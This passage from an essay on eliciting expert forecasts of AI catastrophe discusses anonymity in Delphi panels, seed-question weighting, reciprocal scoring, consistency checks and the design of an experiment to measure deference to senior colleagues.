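On three sets of hacking tests where the true success rates of AI agents were known, the panels' estimates correlated strongly with those rates, at 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models used. Anonymous feedback did not contribute to this accuracy, because each panelist answered only once and never saw the others' estimates. Lorenz and Fritz did use two rounds when they repeated the human studies, but they could compare those results only with the human experts' answers, which may themselves be wrong.

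In the ransomware study, the AI panels' estimates differed systematically from the human panel's. Lorenz and Fritz traced the difference to an ambiguity in the question, and a clearer version produced consistent estimates. Without the rationales, an observer might have attributed the difference to the panelists. An organiser who wants to know whether hiding names changes estimates should therefore first check that everyone understands the question the same way.

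### Why the panels can't be compared with one another

No team varied anonymity within a panel. Saeri's panel and the tournament differed in how anonymous they were, but comparing their forecasts can't show the effect of anonymity because their definitions were too different. Saeri's panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030, while the tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Even a "catastrophe" in the tournament required the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, whereas Saeri and colleagues required only one million deaths or a large financial loss.

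The format of a question can also greatly change the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. The researchers then showed them a list of unlikely events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning (about one in 300,000), and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

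The list may have corrected people's sense of small probabilities, or it may have just prompted them to give small numbers. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, who may be less easily swayed. But if the format can change answers this much, researchers can detect an effect of anonymity only by comparing panels that answer the same questions in the same format.

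Who agrees to join a panel can also skew its results. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They invited 826 people through their own database and panelists' recommendations, and 163 completed the survey. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks were not real. Anonymity can't correct for the absence of people who never joined, but it might persuade some of them to take part if they stay away because they fear being publicly associated with the topic.

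### Famous estimates, familiar colleagues and interested employers

Some of the best-known estimates of AI risk are already in print, so panelists can know a famous colleague's estimate before they meet, whereas in most fields they would have to hear it in person. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, published a table of existential risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020) that put the risk from AI over the next century at about one in ten. Karger recalls tournament discussions in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's numbers and a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinions and not evidence. He says such exchanges made no progress.

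This is deference to a prominent person, and making every participant anonymous would not have prevented it, because a facilitator can't hide a famous estimate that panelists have already read. But asking panelists for their reasons can reveal the deference, and the facilitator can then merge the rationales that rely on Ord's table.

Anonymity might help people more if they have publicly given their own estimate, since they could change it without anyone noticing. Interviewers now often ask public figures how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist and put it at about 15%. Nobody seems to have checked whether experts on AI risk give different figures in anonymous surveys than in public. A researcher could do this by comparing panelists' published estimates with their anonymous ones, if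 the panelists agreed.

Members of these panels are also likely to know one another. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly by asking panelists to nominate colleagues, so some panelists knew of at least one other person who might be taking part. Among the paper's authors outside the core team, many of whom were panelists, five list the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as an affiliation and four list the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley. Panelists who work together may discuss the survey. But with 272 panelists, most comments would still have come from strangers.

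About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers advertised on the movement's online forum. Their notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, quotes praise from the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and also quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament, but Muehlhauser expected to fund later forecasting work that would learn from its results. Some experts may therefore have had reason to care what people outside their team would think of their forecasts.

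Experts who have read the same books and attended the same events may start with similar errors, as the IDEA forecasting groups apparently did. Hiding names during the rounds cannot correct errors the experts already had.

The best reason for anonymity in this field is probably the panelists' employers. An employee who thinks their company's products could cause a catastrophe may be unwilling to say so under their own name. Of the 227 people in Saeri's panel whose type of employer is known, nine worked for companies developing the most advanced AI and 12 worked for governments. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a website about the study, adds that the panel included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes and of financial firms.

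A civil servant or company researcher might want anonymity before making several of the published comments. One accuses governments of already using AI to discriminate against Uyghurs and Palestinians, and another criticises Meta's chatbots for starting erotic conversations with children. But academics often write such things under their own names, so the comments don't prove that anonymity made anyone more candid.

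However, anonymity also conceals conflicts of interest. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panelists may work for organisations with a stake in AI, and argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of such interests. Aggregation does limit it, since with about 120 people rating dangerous capabilities, one person changing an answer from 100% to 0% would lower the average by less than one percentage point. But anonymity could increase the influence of a biased comment, because readers who don't know that its author works for an AI company can't discount it.

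A facilitator could deal with this by labelling each comment with the writer's type of employer, much as ExpertLens often shows a participant's role. In a panel like this one, the label might reveal who wrote the comment. If the nine company employees chose topics at the same rate as everyone else, only about four of them rated dangerous capabilities, and colleagues who knew the field could probably guess which of the four wrote a given comment. A broader label, such as "works in industry", would protect them better but would group employees of leading AI developers with people who work for banks.

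## Testing anonymity when the forecasts cannot be scored

Researchers can test whether hiding names reduces conformity among panelists even when the question is about human extinction, because they only need to see how the answers change. To test whether it improves accuracy, they need to know the right answer. They would have to wait until 2100 to score forecasts of whether humanity will survive until then, by which time most of today's panelists will have died, and nobody could score the forecasts if humanity had gone extinct.

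Promising to pay for accuracy later can make forecasts worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays for accuracy after the quarter ends, the forecaster gets paid only if the firm survives, so the most profitable answer is zero, whatever the true risk. A panelist who expects to be paid in 2100 for forecasting the risk of extinction has the same incentive.

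Organisers must therefore use substitutes, such as questions with known answers or predictions of other people's forecasts. Each can detect some kinds of bad forecasting but not others.

### Seed questions and Cooke's weights

Roger Cooke's Classical Model (1991) weights experts by their answers to seed questions. For each question, an expert gives a median, a lower value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

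The analyst counts how many true answers fall in each interval. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected shares by at least as much through chance. With ten seed questions, an expert whose intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers scores 0.83, and one whose intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002. The analyst multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, then gives more weight to experts with higher results.

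Most experts do badly on this test. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports that 73% of 322 experts in older studies had calibration scores below 0.05. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues) reports that performance weights did better than equal weights in 76 of 78 studies. But the analysts tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, which favours weighting. Hemming and her co-authors applied the method to the Great Barrier Reef exercise and found that it could improve the estimates but was not guaranteed to.

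The method assumes that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on the question of interest. Hanea and Nane recommend taking seed questions from the same field and asking them in exactly the same format, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities depend on one another. A panel on AI catastrophe could answer seed questions about next year's AI incidents, but no seed question closely resembles extinction by 2100. The Classical Model also works best for estimates of quantities and needs many more seed questions to score the probabilities of events.

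Low probabilities make this shortage worse. Suppose every event in a set has a true probability of 1%. A panelist who always says 1% will have an average Brier score only 0.0016 better than one who always says 5%. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 100 independent questions. Yet the two panelists' forecasts differ by a factor of five, compared with a factor of eight between the experts and the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

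An experiment on anonymity only has to use seed questions to show whether panels do better with or without names, whereas performance weighting has to use them to identify the best panelists. However, the effect of names may depend on the question. Panelists can check their answer to a seed question about AI incidents against past data, but may have little more than a colleague's reputation to go on when estimating the risk of extinction. If so, seed questions would understate how much panelists defer to colleagues on the questions that matter most. Experimenters can check this without knowing the answers, by comparing how far panelists move toward senior colleagues' estimates on both kinds of question.

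### Near-term questions about AI

Questions about AI that resolve within a few years are closer to the subject than most seed questions. In the tournament, participants underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

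The experts' higher estimate of extinction risk was not necessarily better, because someone who is right about how fast AI will improve can still be wrong about how dangerous it will be. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to their estimates of long-run risk.

Using near-term questions in an experiment on anonymity could also make panels that expect little change look more accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving trends. The same rule would not predict an unprecedented catastrophe. Questions about fast-changing quantities, such as scores on new AI benchmarks, would reduce this problem.

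Prizes can distort the answers too. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2025), Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues showed that when the highest total score wins a contest, even the best forecaster can have a reason to report more moderate probabilities than they believe, however many questions there are. Organisers can avoid this by paying each panelist according to their own score alone.

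### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring scores forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the unknown answer. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. They can then score a forecast about 2100 as soon as both teams have answered. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, their best prediction of its median is their own honest estimate.

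In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on ten questions that resolved within a month, about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. On another measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the group competing for accuracy did slightly better than the group predicting superforecasters.

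As Lehmann points out, this test made it easier for reciprocal scoring to succeed. Participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they could expect to be nearly right, rather than one another's. In their theoretical argument, Karger and colleagues also assume that forecasters believe careful work will lead everyone to the same answer. That is a poor assumption for the risk of human extinction from AI, since experts and superforecasters argued about it for months and still disagreed.

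If panelists expect others to be wrong, reciprocal scoring rewards conformity. Suppose a panelist believes that the risk of extinction is 20%, but expects the other team's median to be 3%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, reporting 20% costs 0.0289 and reporting 3% costs nothing. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize, so their best report is a weighted average:

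report = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of others) / (α + π)

α is how much the panelist cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. If the two are equal, this panelist reports 11.5%. If π is three times as large as α, the panelist reports 7.25%. A larger prize produces more conformity, and hiding names doesn't reduce it because the panelist is trying to match a number, not win anyone's approval.

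Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann describes a game in which two players earn rewards for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to win by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and his co-authors reply that in a large team, somebody else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding it, there is a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) that they all miss it. Their argument may hold for an obscure article, but not for an AI company's secret test results, which everyone outside the company would miss.

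Forecasters may also collude. In an experiment by Gao and others that Lehmann reviews, people played a simple game many times and soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. People who received a fixed payment were more truthful, though honesty required no effort in that game. Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is on each team to prevent collusion. Hidden membership would be useful on such a panel even if nobody deferred to status.

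The tournament's results show that reciprocal scores on AI risk are hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of extinction. In their paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues also report that the people most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of its risk. People who understand their colleagues may also judge risks better. But if people tend to assume that others agree with them, those with typical views will predict the median well whether or not it is right.

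In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose asking panelists for both their own forecast and a prediction of the other team's. If only the prediction can earn a prize, panelists can give 20% as their own forecast and 3% as their prediction without reducing their chance of winning. They also warn that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. An experiment on anonymity therefore should not measure accuracy with reciprocal scores, which reward predicting the other team's forecast. If seeing names led both teams to follow the same famous estimate, their medians would move closer together and their scores would improve, even if the estimate was wrong.

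### Checking whether probabilities fit together

Readers can find some errors in a forecast without knowing what will happen. For example, a panelist is wrong to rate extinction by 2050 as more likely than extinction by 2100. A panelist's overall estimate for an outcome should also equal the average of their estimates with and without some earlier event, weighted by how likely they think that event is.

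The sceptics in the 2023 project on AI risk said that a finding about self-copying models would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. They gave that finding about a 1% chance, so to be consistent, they needed an estimate of about 0.09% without it. If a sceptic had given the finding a 20% chance, the answers would have contradicted one another, because 20% of 1% is 0.2%, which is more than the overall estimate of 0.1%. Karger and colleagues recommend building larger trees of such questions, for example linking AI's skill at software engineering to later economic growth and then to catastrophe.

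These checks can catch careless answers. In the 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring, the researchers excluded 72 of the 1,479 people who completed the survey because they gave logically impossible forecasts on at least two questions. An example would be a 25% chance that the temperature will be below 60 degrees but only a 5% chance that it will be below 70. Analysts should check each person's answers separately, because the group's medians can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent.

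Consistent answers can still be badly wrong. A panelist who gives every catastrophe a probability of zero will pass every consistency check, and so will one who copies all of a famous colleague's answers. But the checks could help detect deference. If a panelist moves their headline estimate toward a senior colleague's without changing the estimates it is based on, their answers will no longer be consistent. This would suggest that the panelist followed the colleague without accepting the colleague's reasons.

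### Tests that a good estimate should pass

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz evaluated AI panels' estimates of quantities that nobody can observe, such as the chance that an attacker with particular tools will succeed. They could not verify these estimates, so they looked for signs of error. To count as reliable, a panel had to be accurate on similar questions with known answers and respond to relevant evidence. They treated agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence.

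Lorenz and Fritz tested whether the panels used evidence by asking them to estimate how well AI agents did on three sets of hacking tests, with and without identifying the agents and the tests. On two of the sets, the estimates' correlation with the true success rates was 0.97 and 0.92 with this information, but −0.22 and −0.40 without it. The panels' accuracy therefore depended on what they knew about the agents and tests, not just on patterns in the numbers.

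Passing these tests doesn't show that a panel can forecast the distant future. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the median estimates from two leading AI models differed by a factor of 2.6 for the year 2300 under high warming.

Feedback also made the AI panels look more certain than they should have. In the repeat of the ransomware study, feedback reduced the average difference between personas on the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5. Differences between models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4, so a reader who saw just one model's panel would have given its agreement too much weight.

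The human experts in that study also moved toward their panel's average, but generally didn't mention this in their rationales. An experiment on anonymity should therefore measure conformity from changes in panelists' forecasts rather than from their explanations.

### The missing experiment

To find out what names do, an organiser could randomly assign whole panels to named or unattributed feedback and keep everything else the same. Assigning individuals within a panel would not work as well, because those who saw names would influence the others through their revised answers. The experiment could run as follows:

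1. Each panel has a similar mix of senior and junior experts. Panelists learn who the other members are and privately rate one another's expertise, as in Burgman's workshops. Membership is therefore known in both conditions, and only the attribution of answers differs.
2. Panelists answer alone and write rationales. They know that the others might see their names, but not whether their panel will, so the prospect of being named affects both conditions equally.
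3. The facilitator removes self-identifying remarks from every rationale, then returns all the answers and rationales. Half the panels see a name beside each one.
4. Panelists answer again, knowing whether their colleagues will see their names beside these answers.
5. A week later, they answer once more in private. The researchers promise never to show these answers to the panel.

The questions would include seed questions, near-term questions about AI and the probability of extinction. For each one, the researchers could estimate how strongly panelists moved toward their senior colleagues:

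change in answer = a × (senior panelists' average − own first answer) + b × (panel median − own first answer)

If *a* is larger in the named panels, naming the panelists increased deference. The formula includes the median so that following the majority does not count as deferring to rank. For probabilities, the researchers should use the logarithm of the odds. Otherwise, a tenfold increase from 0.1% to 1% would count for less than a move from 10% to 12%.

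The researchers could measure accuracy by scoring each panel's median on the seed questions. They should report results separately for questions where the senior panelists' initial estimates were closer to the truth than the panel's, and for questions where they were further away. Naming panelists might improve accuracy on the first group and reduce it on the second, and an overall average could hide both effects.

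The last private answers would help to separate persuasion from the wish for approval. A panelist who goes from 2% to 10% in front of the panel and back to 3% in private was probably moved by the wish for approval. Some people will stick to an answer just because they have already given it, so the gap between the answers given to the panel and in private will understate this influence. News during the week may also change people's minds, but it should affect both conditions equally.

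On the extinction question, the experiment could measure deference and the gap between public and private answers, but not accuracy. The researchers could add a test like Lorenz and Fritz's by giving a random half of the panels in each condition a relevant new fact before the second round. If named panels followed their senior members and ignored the fact, while unattributed panels responded to it, that would be a reason to distrust the named panels' estimates.

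### Why 120 people can count as 28

Panelists who have seen the same feedback influence one another, so their answers are not independent. The usual correction is the design effect, where m is the number of people in a panel and r is the correlation between their results:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

For ten panels of 12 people with an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3. The 120 participants therefore provide about as much information as 28 independent people, or 14 in each condition. If the correlation were 0.1, they would provide about as much as 57.

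| Design | Participants | Design effect | Equivalent independent participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 panels of 12 | 120 | 4.3 | 28 |
| 10 panels of 24 | 240 | 7.9 | 30 |
| 20 panels of 12 | 240 | 4.3 | 56 |
| Constructed feedback, one person at a time | 120 | 1 | 120 |

Adding more panels would make an effect easier to detect, while making each panel bigger would hardly help. With an effective sample of only 28 participants, the experiment would probably miss any effect much smaller than one standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, it would need about 1,500 people in 125 panels. By comparison, Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts for their study of AI risks.

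Using just one panel for each condition would be worse still. Lorenz and Fritz note that the two human panels in Murray and colleagues' study of AI and malware differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on the same tasks. If only one of them had seen names, an organiser might have mistaken an ordinary difference between panels for an effect of anonymity.

With constructed feedback, as in Bolger and colleagues' simulated groups, detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 350 participants instead of 1,500. Half the participants would see the experts' names beside the prepared answers, and half would not. The rationales can be identical in both conditions, whereas in real panels they would be similar only on average. The researchers would need the experts' permission to show their names, and should use answers from many experts so that the result doesn't depend on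 one person's reputation.

Constructed feedback would mainly reveal informational influence. A participant who will never meet the famous expert has little reason to seek that expert's approval, and no colleagues will see the participant's answer. To measure the fear of contradicting a senior colleague, researchers would still need real panels whose members expect to work together again.
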